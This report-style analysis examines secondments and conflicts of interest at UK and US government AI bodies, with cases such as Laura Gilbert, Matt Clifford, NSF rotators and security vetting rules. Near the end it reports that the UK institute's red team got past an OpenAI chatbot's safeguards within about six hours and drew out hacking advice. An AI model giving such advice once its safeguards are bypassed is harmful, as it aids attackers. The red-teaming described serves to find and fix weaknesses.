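Laura Gilbert founded the data science team in Downing Street and, in 2023, the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for public services. She left in January 2025. In an openDemocracy investigation, *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, Shone (2026) reported that the institute, the former prime minister's policy and consulting organisation, then hired the official leading the government's AI programme and sent them straight back to the same job. Shone called this a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from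 lobbying old colleagues.

Gilbert gave a different account to openDemocracy (2026). She said she had returned briefly to help her technical team move into DSIT and to hand over to an interim replacement. She also said she was seconded from the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation in Oxford, not the Tony Blair Institute. The Tony Blair Institute said she had "agreed to help oversee the transfer of her team into DSIT". The Ellison Institute did not respond. After four months, Gilbert left DSIT again and became the Tony Blair Institute's head of AI.

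A biography from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research body, supports her account of who employed her. It lists her as a programme head at the Ellison Institute, seconded for one day a week to the Tony Blair Institute and another to DSIT. It calls her an expert adviser at DSIT, which is a broader role than a handover. The Ellison and Tony Blair institutes therefore shared her time, and the claim that one of them put her back in her old job looks too simple.

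The loophole exists whichever account is right, because the rules define lobbying as communicating with the government to influence it on behalf of an outside employer. A secondee's advice to colleagues is part of the government job, so a lobbying ban would hardly restrict it, even though an outside employer still pays the secondee. Protection against conflicts of interest then has to come from the secondment agreement and the host's decisions about which work to assign.

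openDemocracy described Gilbert's secondment as part of a wider pattern. The Tony Blair Institute paid for Tom Westgarth, a senior policy adviser, to spend 11 months at DSIT from November 2024. His LinkedIn page said that he advised on carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main AI strategy. Faculty, a British AI company, sent DSIT a member of staff for four months from October 2024, and later won public contracts worth £6 million and £4.5 million. Those contracts came from other departments, and the timing alone does not connect them to the secondment. The government would not describe the person's work, which makes the suspicion harder to dismiss.

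Jim Killock of the digital rights group Open Rights Group objected that such staff would help large technology companies establish themselves throughout government. The Blair institute replied that Westgarth had announced his secondment at the time. A government spokesperson defended the use of outside expertise and said "the usual propriety and ethics rules apply for all of our secondees". The dispute over federal posts that Eric Schmidt helped to fund was similar, with critics objecting to the source of the money and officials citing the rules.

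### Matt Clifford at ARIA and Anthropic

Matt Clifford had chaired ARIA, the public agency for ambitious research, since 2022 and had written the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director for international affairs, in charge of its dealings with governments outside North America, and planned to stay at ARIA. Holding both jobs at once raises the same conflicts as secondment or leave, but more sharply.

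Officials had known about the plan for a month. The science minister, McDonald (2026), wrote to Parliament that they learned of it on 31 July and assessed it under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed with the department's interim permanent secretary that Clifford would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and that safeguards would prevent the company from benefiting from ARIA's information.

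Anthropic announced the job for Clifford, chair of the UK innovation agency ARIA, on 2 September. The company said that ARIA and the business ministry had both agreed to the arrangement, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on purchases and programme spending (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). That is a fair point about individual grants, but a chair also oversees those executives and can learn what the agency intends to fund. Clifford explained his move in an online post, saying that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's effects.

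Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, calling the new post a "global lobbying role" and asking what assessment officials had made before they approved it. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign from ARIA and announced it the next day, saying he did not want the Anthropic job to become "a distraction from ARIA's incredible work". Stan (2026) noted in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that The Guardian described Clifford as forced out under pressure from senior MPs, while he presented the decision as his own.

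After Matt Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked the government to publish its assessment and advice, and to say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). Byrne also complained that the department had not told the committee about the resignation directly.

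Clifford did not leave at once. McDonald agreed that he would stay as chair until 6 November while the department began to look for a successor, under tighter terms:

- Clifford had to stay out of decisions on the wider AI sector that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly.
- ARIA could agree no partnerships with Anthropic during the period.
- Clifford could not use the post to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile.
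- ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using these measures.

Unlike the August terms, which restricted Clifford, the ban on partnerships restricted ARIA itself, so one person's conflict ruled out a possible research partner for two months. The wider recusal also illustrates how hard it is to separate one AI company's interests from those of its field, especially at an agency that funds a good deal of AI research.

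McDonald expressed confidence in the measures but asked officials to consider stronger procedures. He gave the dates and terms of the arrangement but not the assessment behind it. He also did not answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to resolve.

The government had been more open about Clifford's earlier role as the prime minister's unpaid AI adviser. When he took it up in January 2025, a minister told Parliament in a written answer (Clark, 2025, *Matt Clifford*) that Clifford had declared his outside interests and that the agreed safeguards were on the government's website. In 2026 the main details came out only after the announcement and the letters from MPs.

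In the US, Section 205 would bar a regular federal employee from representing Anthropic to US agencies, regardless of any recusal agreed with an ethics official. A part-time adviser would face a narrower ban. An equivalent British rule might have stopped Clifford from dealing with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf while he led a public agency, without officials having to design the limits themselves.

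### What the remedies cost

Each of the usual remedies deals with only some of the four conflicts.

| Remedy | Shares | Job to return to | Loyalty to colleagues | Knowledge carried home | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling shares | Removes the conflict, except for unvested units | No effect | No effect | No effect | Recruits with valuable shares may refuse |
| Recusal | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm if the tie is known | Helps only if it covers rivals' models | The host loses the person's best work |
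| Cooling-off period after the assignment | No effect | Little effect | No effect | Helps as the information ages | A harder return may deter recruits |
| Publishing names and employers | Exposes the conflict | Exposes the conflict | Rarely exposes it | Lets rivals object | Some recruits may want privacy |

Selling shares is the cleanest way to remove the conflict of interest that comes from owning them. The US government offers regular employees a certificate that lets them postpone capital gains tax on a required sale if they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds. A researcher with a taxable gain of $100,000, taxed at 20%, could postpone a $20,000 bill. But the certificate does not help people who would have to give up unvested stock units, a loss that Scott Kupor of OPM identified as the main obstacle to hiring from companies. Employees of private companies may also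 have no easy way to sell their shares. Requiring full divestment would therefore exclude some of the most experienced candidates, and it would not remove the conflict created by having a job to return to.

Recusal deters few recruits because nobody has to give anything up, so officials favour it. The drawback appears later, when a specialist has little useful work. Recusal suits a large agency with many unrelated projects much better than a small testing institute. It also depends on a complete list of conflicts, and people are more likely to declare a shareholding than a friendship.

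A cooling-off period would do the most to protect rivals' secrets. The home employer could take a returning secondee back at once but keep them away from competing models and safety tests for three or six months. Details of one model may lose their value in that time, though knowledge of a general weakness may stay useful for longer. The company would have to enforce the restriction within its own teams, and the government would have little means of checking.

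A full waiting period outside the company is harder on the person. The Business Appointment Rules let a department find temporary work for someone who has to wait, or consider paying them if it cannot. That makes a long wait more acceptable to recruits but makes an assignment that may have lasted only a year more expensive. The best evidence that such limits deter people is GAO's 2022 review of IPA assignments, which found that some candidates turned down assignments because of them. The review doesn't show how many others would have refused, or whether the agencies found equally good replacements.

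Publication is the least burdensome of the four. It lets developers, legislators and journalists ask about a biased test, though it cannot stop one. At present the UK publishes the names of many senior appointees but not their home employers, which matter most. An institute worried about recruits' privacy or safety could publish the employer, the type of assignment and the work each person must avoid, and give names only for senior posts. Few researchers would turn down a job over that, and before handing over its model, a developer could find out whether a competitor's employee was on the team.

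## Security vetting and nationality requirements

A researcher who joins a government testing institute may wait months for access to classified work while officials check their background, which can use up a large part of a one-year assignment. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for most technical jobs, while the US reserves full security clearances for its own citizens.

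### What vetting protects

To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps are hardest and what help would overcome them. Some of that knowledge is classified. The test results are also sensitive, because an attacker could use a list of the prompts that produced dangerous answers.

The UK AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team expects to work more closely with the security services over the next year, according to its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* advert. The institute's cyber team tests whether unreleased models can find and exploit software flaws. The *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* advert lists the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, among that team's partners.

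Developers also want to know who will handle their unreleased models, but vetting gives them only limited reassurance. Vetting officers look mainly for dishonesty and for anything that could expose a person to bribery or blackmail. At the highest UK level, they review all of an applicant's assets, so they would probably learn about shares in an AI company. But they do not decide which models the applicant may test, so a researcher can pass even this level of vetting with a serious conflict of interest.

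### The UK levels

Everyone who works for a UK government department, including temporary staff and contractors, must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). The employer carries out this check, which is not a formal clearance. Three levels of clearance above the BPSS are relevant to AI researchers, and each adds to the checks below it. The UK government's *National security vetting* guidance sets out what each level covers.

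| Level | What officials examine | UK residence usually expected | Target time | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline check (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | No fixed minimum | Depends on the employer | Official material, the lowest classification |
| Counter-terrorist check (CTC) | Also a security questionnaire, personnel files, spent convictions and Security Service (MI5) records | At least 2 years | 25 days | Some sensitive sites, and information useful to terrorists |
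| Security check (SC) | Also credit history | 2 to 5 years | 25 days | Regular access to Secret material and occasional, supervised access to Top Secret |
| Developed vetting (DV) | Also full finances, a long interview and interviews with referees | About 10 years, sometimes 5 | 95 days | Regular access to Top Secret material |

The DV interview usually lasts about three hours. According to the UK government's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* guidance for applicants, it covers family, money, drug use, political views and foreign travel.

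Residence matters because officials need records they can check, and someone who has lived abroad has fewer of them in Britain. At the baseline level, the UK government's *Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) Policy* (2024) lets an employer accept the risk of hiring someone with limited UK residence. Access to other countries' classified information can be harder to get. Under the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021), non-British nationals needed five consecutive years in the UK and a job with a UK contractor before the government would consider them.

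The times in the table are the vetting service's January 2023 targets for completing 85% of cases. In November 2022 it completed only 54% of DV cases and 36% of CTC and SC cases on time, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023).

Performance has since improved. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, said in a written answer that the service was meeting all its targets (Parallel Parliament, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, 2025). He repeated this in April 2026 but declined to release detailed figures (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). Applicants therefore have a target but no published average, and the service can meet its target even if 15% of cases take longer.

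### Rules at the UK institute

The UK institute requires the baseline check for every recruit and strongly prefers people eligible for a CTC, though some jobs need no clearance. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical recruits must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status. An American could therefore move to London for an engineering job at the institute, but usually not for a policy job.

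The AI Security Institute is stricter about its most sensitive technical jobs. Its *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio* advert limits the post to UK nationals, including dual nationals. The person appointed will help build the team's access to secure computers, and needs SC clearance and may need DV. The biological models post has no stated nationality limit but requires both clearances. Its application form asks whether candidates are citizens of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance.

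The AI Security Institute's published residence requirements vary. Its careers page lists two years or more for SC, but in recent adverts it says applicants should normally have spent the past five years in the UK. For DV, the careers page lists ten years or more, but the *Expression of Interest* page for Chem-Bio lists only five of the past ten, including 12 consecutive months. Candidates near these minimums would need to ask about the particular post.

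These rules can exclude British citizens too. Suppose a British researcher has spent the past six years at a leading AI company in San Francisco. She has lived in the UK for at most four of the past ten years, so she fails even the more lenient DV test, and she has no recent UK residence to support an SC application. The institute probably wants her because of her experience at that company, but the residence rules count those years against her. She could still take a technical job that needs no clearance.

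### US clearances

US agencies investigate the background of everyone they hire, and they investigate more thoroughly for jobs where a person could do more damage. Staff who handle classified information also need a clearance, usually Secret or Top Secret. Applicants for the most sensitive posts fill in a form that is 136 pages long, according to Cui and colleagues. Investigators check criminal, credit and government records, and for Top Secret they also interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials then decide whether to grant the clearance. People with a clearance may still see only the classified information their job requires.

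The US sets no general minimum period of residence, but Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton issued in 1995, limits clearances to US citizens. An agency with a compelling need for a foreign employee's special expertise can grant them limited access for a particular project. It can show them only information the US would release to their country, and investigators must be able to check the past ten years of their life.

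The latest official times come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. From January to March 2026, the whole process took an average of 148 days for high-risk positions, which include those with Top Secret clearance, and 85 days for moderate-risk ones, which include Secret. The targets are 75 and 40 days. The high-risk average was down from 205 days in the previous quarter, and the council expected little change from April to June. However, the backlog of investigations grew that spring, which could lengthen waits again.

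These averages leave out the slowest 10% of cases. A researcher with business ties abroad could easily be among them, since such ties need extra investigation. Counting every case raised the average time for the investigation stage alone from 67 days to 82 for high-risk positions in April to June.

The figures may also contain errors. *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on a recruitment company's blog, reports that GAO found inaccuracies in 36 of the 42 official timing statistics it sampled. GAO has also found that agencies missed their goals for nearly every stage of the process.

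The Performance Accountability Council estimates in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) that about 80% of people going through federal vetting can start work before the final decision. They start after a preliminary decision based on early checks, which took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 for moderate-risk ones in April to June 2026.

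A preliminary decision lets someone start the job, but they also need an interim clearance to see classified material. LawAI recommends interim clearances for the Tech Force because they can save months. It found that agencies use them unevenly, perhaps because agencies overestimate the chance that officials will later refuse the full clearance.

### Foreign nationals at NIST

Two rules keep most foreign researchers out of ordinary federal jobs. Congress bars most agencies from paying noncitizens, with exceptions for groups such as refugees and permanent residents who intend to become citizens. The Defense Department is exempt from this ban. A separate rule limits appointments in the competitive service, which covers most civilian posts, to US citizens and nationals.

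A foreign researcher can still work at NIST as a guest, because guests are not federal employees and someone else can pay them. Guests do not need a clearance for unclassified work, and the US center's own tests are unclassified.

The Commerce Department runs security checks on foreign guests, and export law limits what they may see. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can legally count as exporting it to that person's country. A foreign guest would face few obstacles in developing a better way to score tests on public models, but before giving the same guest an unreleased model, the center would have to check the export rules and its agreement with the developer.

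### How much of an assignment a delay uses up

A researcher on a 12-month assignment loses 25% of the time available for classified work if full access takes three months, and 50% if it takes six. The table applies the same calculation to the official UK targets and US averages, assuming vetting starts on the first day of the assignment.

| Time until full access | Share of 12 months lost | Share of 24 months lost |
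|---|---:|---:|
| 25 days (UK target for SC) | 7% | 3% |
| 85 days (US average for Secret) | 23% | 12% |
| Three months | 25% | 12.5% |
| 95 days (UK target for DV) | 26% | 13% |
| 148 days (US average for Top Secret) | 41% | 20% |
| Six months | 50% | 25% |

When the work comes in large projects, a delay in access can reduce a researcher's output by a larger proportion than it reduces their working time. If a classified test takes four months from design to report, a researcher with access from the first day could finish three in a year. A three-month delay leaves time for two and a six-month delay for one, so losing half the year means losing two-thirds of the tests.

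A longer assignment halves the share lost. This may help explain why the UK institute gives its senior temporary recruits 24-month contracts.

### Ways to reduce the loss

A new arrival waiting for clearance can start on unclassified work, such as building testing software, studying public models or checking whether colleagues' results are consistent. If she is half as useful as usual during a six-month wait, the assignment loses the equivalent of three months instead of six. This works less well for someone the institute recruited specifically for classified tests, or for a company researcher who is also barred from tests of her own company's models.

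UK officials can start national security vetting as soon as they have confirmed a person's identity and right to work, according to the UK government (2024). Applicants should not leave their current job until they have clearance and a start date. Secondees can easily follow this advice because their home employer keeps paying them while they wait.

The institute still has to wait for her, which is a problem if it needs her urgently. Researchers also cannot get cleared in advance in case a government job comes up, because a sponsoring organisation has to confirm that a specific role requires clearance.

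In the US, an AI company with classified contracts may already have cleared staff, but it would gain little by seeking new clearances itself just before an assignment. ClearanceJobs, a trade publication, reports that defence contractors' staff wait an average of 243 days for Top Secret clearance and 197 for Secret, well above the government-wide averages.

Transferring a clearance is the fastest remedy for people who already have one. Within the US Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), accepting a previously vetted person takes up to two days. The council has no reliable figure for transfers to other departments, such as Commerce. In the UK the sponsoring organisation owns the clearance, so the institute would have to arrange to take it over when a researcher moves.

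The UK institute lists an existing SC or DV clearance as an advantage for its biological models post. But an institute that relied on transferring existing clearances would tend to recruit from defence and intelligence bodies, because few researchers at universities or AI companies have ever needed a clearance.

### A proposal to admit more noncitizens

In *Governing by Assignment*, Cui and colleagues argue that the US government excludes too much scientific talent. In 2022, people on temporary visas earned 17,091 of the 45,924 research doctorates in science and engineering that US universities awarded.

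Cui and colleagues' solution relies on the wording of the ban, which forbids agencies to *pay* most noncitizens. If a university covered an assignee's whole salary, as the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows, the agency would pay the researcher nothing and the ban should not apply. The health department tells managers who want to bring in a noncitizen this way to consult its lawyers first. Cui and colleagues knew of no agency that had tried this.

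They argue from pay and hiring law and do not address security, the main objection for an AI testing institute. An unpaid assignment would not make anyone eligible for a clearance. Even on unclassified work, a researcher might learn how to get past an unreleased model's safeguards, and a foreign government could pressure the researcher's relatives in that country to obtain that information. Export law would also apply.

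Security concerns about foreign researchers are serious for tests that involve biological weapons or cyberattacks. They are much weaker for research on statistics or public models, because an adversary could find most of what they would see there from other sources. The UK institute already separates its jobs in roughly this way, and the US center could do the same.

In many cases, money would limit the scheme more than security requirements would. The agency could not reimburse any of the salary, so a university could take part only if it was willing to pay the researcher itself or had a donor to cover the cost. A donor's involvement would revive the dispute over who pays for government experts.

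## How assignments have worked in practice

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, has the longest record of borrowing scientists for government work. It has borrowed them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) since 1970. Auditors have counted these scientists, calculated their cost and found gaps in the controls on their conflicts of interest, but nobody has established whether they make NSF better at choosing research. The AI safety institutes are much newer, and most of what is known about assignments there comes from a few interviews and news reports.

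### Rotators at the National Science Foundation

NSF calls its temporary scientists "rotators". Most come on IPA assignments, and NSF reimburses their universities for most of the cost. A smaller group takes unpaid leave and joins NSF as temporary federal employees. Many rotators are program directors, who choose outside experts to review research proposals and, after the reviews, recommend which ones to fund. Others have run divisions.

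GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) is the fullest audit of the scheme. GAO analysed ten years of staffing and cost data and read every IPA agreement from the 2017 fiscal year. It also interviewed seven current and former staff, which is enough to illustrate problems but not to show how common they are.

| Measure | IPA rotators at NSF |
|---|---|
| Number, 2008 to 2017 | 162 to 190 at the end of each fiscal year |
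| Average share of the workforce | About 12% |
| Average share of staff costs | About 17% |
| Executive posts in the science directorates, November 2017 | 29 of 88 |
| Salaries above the $187,000 ceiling for senior federal executives, 2017 | 63 of 162 |

By these percentages, a rotator cost about 50% more than the average member of NSF's other staff, though the comparison is unfair because the other staff include administrative workers. NSF's inspector general also calculated that NSF spent about $6.7 million more on rotators in the 2012 fiscal year than it would have spent on permanent employees. That was about $35,000 for each of the 190 rotators.

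Rotators cost more partly because their university salaries were not subject to a federal cap and their benefits were more generous. NSF also paid for living allowances, trips home for research and up to $10,000 a year in lost consulting income. Rotators in executive posts cost even more. The NSF Office of Inspector General reported that NSF spent nearly $8.9 million on 27 executives on IPA assignments in 2015, or about $330,000 each, and that this money could have funded research.

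The pay figures are especially relevant to AI because 36 of the 63 rotators above the $187,000 ceiling worked in the computing or engineering directorates. NSF considered salary caps ranging from about $185,000 to $240,000 but rejected them because lower caps would have hurt recruitment most in those two fields.

Starting in fiscal year 2017, NSF stopped compensating rotators for lost consulting income, limited trips home to 12 a year and required universities to cover at least 10% of a new rotator's salary and benefits. Universities paid the required share for 54 of the first 55 rotators under the new rule, and more than the minimum for 16 of them. Universities may have been more willing to share costs with NSF than with NASA, which dropped a similar target, because they depend on NSF's grants and benefit from knowing how it works.

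NSF's own *Rotator Study* (Freyman, 2022) later compared rotators with federal employees in similar jobs and found that rotators had become cheaper by the 2019 fiscal year. Universities were paying more of the cost, and federal employees had become more expensive. The comparison covers only salaries and benefits. In 2017 NSF also spent $3.1 million on rotators' living allowances and $1.1 million on their research travel, and including those costs could reduce or eliminate the saving.

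### Turnover and inexperience

NSF acknowledged in its staffing plan that constant turnover made it hard to hand work over smoothly. To limit the disruption, it often pairs a rotator with a permanent employee. In November 2017, rotators led six of NSF's seven science directorates, each with a federal employee as deputy.

The executives GAO interviewed liked pairing rotators with permanent staff. Rotators knew the research community, while the permanent staff knew the agency. One program director recalled a rotating executive without such a partner, whose steep learning curve caused inefficiency for a year, which would be half of a two-year assignment.

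In a separate audit, the NSF Office of Inspector General found that rotating executives generally lacked a working knowledge of federal management. NSF also left them out of its performance management system. GAO's 2022 audit likewise found no formal reviews for people on detail at four other agencies.

Rotators can also affect permanent colleagues' careers. One employee told GAO that she had no chance of promotion because NSF filled executive vacancies left by rotators only with other rotators. Another employee had been promoted to an executive post, and 32 of the 88 executives had previously held staff-level jobs at NSF.

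An AI institute could easily adopt the pairing system if it had enough permanent specialists, but a shortage of specialists is the main reason it borrows people. In each pair, the company researcher would know how developers train and test models, and the permanent official would know how to handle classified results or brief a minister. The official could also make the decisions from which the researcher was recused.

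### One rotator's conflicts of interest

*Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (Lerner, 2015) gives the most detailed account of a failed assignment at NSF. It describes a program director who arrived in March 2012 and recommended funding for a proposal that included a letter of support she had written at her home institution. She had also recently worked with two of the researchers who submitted the proposal.

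NSF knew before she came that she would have conflicts, but nobody wrote a plan for managing them. She discussed letters of support with the official responsible for conflicts in her division, who asked her for a list of the affected proposals but never received one. She and her supervisor agreed informally to pass such proposals to colleagues, but she later handled several herself.

The usual safeguards came late. Her financial disclosure form was due in April 2012 but was still missing the following February, and the one she eventually submitted was blank. She took her ethics training on the last permitted day of the year, using an online version meant for experienced staff. She told investigators she had put off everything that was not crucial while she cleared a backlog of proposals.

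NSF's ethics official recommended ending the assignment and having someone outside the division re-examine the grants. NSF let her agreement expire, and she went home in March 2013. But managers asked her supervisor, who had openly defended her, to organise the re-examination. Before the independent reviewer had replied, he told them there was no reason to doubt her impartiality. The reviewer was worried about bias and saw little justification for the grant, which had one favourable review and two negative ones. The supervisor did not pass this on. NSF later proposed to dismiss him, and he retired.

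Lerner, then NSF's inspector general, did not know whether other divisions had similar problems, so her office audited the whole agency. For *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017), the NSF Office of Inspector General tested the computer system that holds proposals and their confidential reviews. A warning was supposed to appear when rotators opened proposals they had once been involved in, and the auditors found the warning in place for every current IPA rotator except one.

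Auditors asked three rotators to open the file for a grant on which they had been the lead researcher, and all three could click past the warning. One directed the division that had funded her project, so she could read the confidential reviews of her proposal. All three were visibly uncomfortable and said they would not normally do this. The test showed that misuse was possible but did not measure how often it happened.

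The auditors also found that three rotators had submitted new research proposals to NSF in 2014 while working there, which its rules forbid. NSF funded two of them, for $329,667 and $783,506, and approved the larger grant on the day the researcher's assignment ended. NSF's lawyers regarded two of the three proposals as continuations of earlier work, which the rules allow, although NSF's system listed all three as new projects. NSF accepted most of the auditors' recommendations but decided that the risk of rotators opening their own proposals was too low to justify changing the system.

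### What applies to AI testing

The simplest lesson for an AI institute is to settle conflicts of interest before the work starts. Managers could withhold access to unreleased models until new arrivals complete the disclosure form and ethics training, and a written plan could list the models each person must not test. The institute could also block that person's access to those models' files on its computers, because a busy person might not follow a warning. If a conflict comes to light later, someone outside the team should check the work.

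NSF's experience is a less reliable guide to how much useful work a recused person could do at an AI institute. NSF's panels evaluated about 48,100 proposals in fiscal year 2014, so a program director barred from one university's proposals still had plenty to review. An AI institute has only a few developers' models to test, so recusal from one developer's models would remove a much larger share of the work.

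Bias is also easier to trace in grant-making than in model testing. A doubtful grant has a named recipient, a sum of money and written reviews, and another expert can read the same proposal years later. A tester who gives up too soon on breaking a safeguard may leave only a report that no weakness was found. A second team could repeat the test only if it still had access to the same version of the model.

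NSF rotators have professional ties that grant-makers need to manage, but they do not usually come from companies whose shares could rise because of their decisions. NSF designed its controls mainly for ties to universities and collaborators. A testing institute that copied them would also need rules on unvested shares and on the secrets of rival companies.

### What rotators bring home

The best-measured benefit of rotators is to their universities. In *Learning by Seconding*, Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein examined whether academics won more NSF money after a colleague returned from a rotation. They matched academics who had received no NSF grants in the five years before the rotation with similar scientists in similar departments that had no returning rotator, then compared how the two groups' funding changed.

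In the five years after a rotator returned, colleagues in the rotator's department raised an average of $201,505 each from NSF, compared with $69,169 for the matched scientists. The gap was widest in the third year, which is consistent with rotators needing time to help colleagues prepare applications.

The three researchers also interviewed rotators, who described pointing colleagues towards subjects with good funding prospects, helping them frame proposals and explaining the application process. They concluded that shared knowledge, not favouritism, produced the increase. The matching makes the result more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, but departments that send someone to NSF may differ from others in ways the data do not capture. The sample included only 37 departments with rotators, because many academics' career histories were incomplete. Extra grants for one department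 may mean fewer for another, so the result does not show a gain for science as a whole.

It does show that people bring valuable knowledge back from an assignment and that their colleagues use it. This is one of the official aims of NSF's scheme. In AI testing, it could be a benefit if a researcher returns with a more consistent way to test models. It could be a serious problem if the knowledge concerns a rival's unreleased model, and colleagues might not know where an idea came from.

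### NSF staff who went out

NSF has also sent its own staff to other institutions. GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2001) covers 45 of these assignments between 1995 and 2000, most of them to universities. They cost about $9.3 million in total, of which NSF paid 78%. Employees went to do research, teach, write or lead projects. The completed assignments lasted 22 months on average.

Of the 33 people who had finished their assignments, 14 had left NSF without completing the government service they owed afterwards. Some of the 14 had retired, and NSF could lawfully excuse people from repaying their expenses. Still, an AI institute that sends researchers to universities to refresh their skills cannot assume they will all stay at the institute afterwards.

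GAO asked NSF for evidence of what a random sample of 15 completed assignments had achieved. NSF had no records for the four people who had since left the agency, and it had some documents for 10 of the other 11. NSF agreed to require a report at the end of each assignment.

Seventeen years later, GAO found that NSF had not fully evaluated its incoming rotators either. NSF said this was difficult because rotators worked alongside permanent staff on the same tasks. It responded with Freyman's study, which showed that rotators came from more states and more kinds of institution than before, and concluded that the programme appeared to help NSF advance science. But the study did not measure the research rotators chose or the decisions they improved.

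### The cuts of 2025

In May 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced in *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025) that it would cut its temporary staff, both IPA rotators and others, from 368 to about 70. AI was one of five fields in which NSF planned to keep temporary posts, along with biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum science and research meant for practical use.

NSF also removed rotators from jobs supervising federal staff. Zhang (2026), in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates*, reports that in October 2024 rotators held six of the eight assistant director posts and half of the 36 division director posts. NSF had kept appointing them as supervisors despite OPM's 2022 guidance. By May 2026, permanent staff headed seven of the eight directorates and the eighth post was vacant.

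NSF said it made the cuts because of the administration's orders to reduce staff and spending, so they are poor evidence that rotators did bad work. It made them simply by not renewing rotators' appointments, which shows how quickly an agency can lose people on temporary terms.

### Accounts from the UK institute

Few people have described their own assignments at an AI institute, and some of the best-known accounts are recruitment or publicity pieces. Before starting his job, Rob Reich explained his motives to the Stanford programme that arranged his leave. Elin's account of her secondment to a UK government department appeared on a civil service careers site. Jade Leung praised the UK institute's fast hiring in an article by the Civil Service Commission promoting its class approvals. Such pieces can explain why people came, but their publishers have little reason to dwell on what went wrong.

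A New York Times report from May 2026, which The Star reprinted, is more independent, although the institute let the reporters in and its staff spoke on the record. It features Xander Davies, an American computer scientist who joined the institute after Harvard rather than take a technology job in San Francisco. Davies leads a "red team", which attacks AI models to find weaknesses before criminals do.

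Davies's team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking advice. The institute tells developers about such problems, and they send back a fix for the team to examine. He said the companies "actually strengthen their system with us". His description suggests that a young researcher can influence a leading company's product from inside government, although it does not show how many weaknesses the companies fixed.

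Many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, according to the report. At the institute, staff other than senior leaders could earn up to £145,000 a year. Some called their government work a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave eventually, but the report does not give the number who leave or where they go.

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, had put money into Anthropic in its early days. After joining the institute he sold those shares, so that they would not create a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. Shares worth $10,000 at the earlier date could therefore have grown to about $2.25 million, before allowing for new shares the company issued. Hogarth called the sale "expensive" but right.

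According to the report, the institute's researchers do not learn how developers train their models, and the institute shares much of its research only with companies and parts of government. This limited sharing could be a drawback for academics who need publications. Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, said she lost sleep over how fast AI was moving compared with the governments that had to respond.

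None of these people described a secondment from an AI company. Davies and Leung were still at the institute in May 2026, and Reich went back to Stanford. Their accounts therefore provide almost no evidence about the hardest case, in which a researcher tests models for a year and then returns to a developer.

### Conrad Stosz's trial period

Conrad Stosz's move to the US center shows how a temporary assignment can serve as a trial for a permanent job. Stosz was director of AI at the White House budget office, where he had helped write the government's rules for its own use of AI. He joined the center on a temporary assignment in April 2024. Stosz wrote on LinkedIn that the assignment had "officially become a full-time gig", and MeriTalk reported in August that he had become the center's permanent head of policy.

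The center was a few months old and still recruiting when it gained an experienced official. After about four months, he and the center knew enough about each other to make a longer commitment.

Moving from a temporary assignment to a permanent job works best within government. Stosz already worked for a federal agency and had no job at an AI company to return to. A professor on an IPA assignment or a temporary recruit at the UK institute could not count on the same result, because they face stricter rules on permanent jobs. One successful move is also too little evidence to estimate how many trial periods end with a permanent job.

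### Collin Burns's four days

Collin Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him to run the US center in April 2026. He was out within days, and there are two accounts of why.

The Washington Post reported that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The article, summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), cited anonymous sources who said officials were concerned that he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's reporting, the White House had only just realised where he used to work, and Burns was asked to resign.

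According to The Daily Signal, Burns was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department instead selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction, but did not give a reason.

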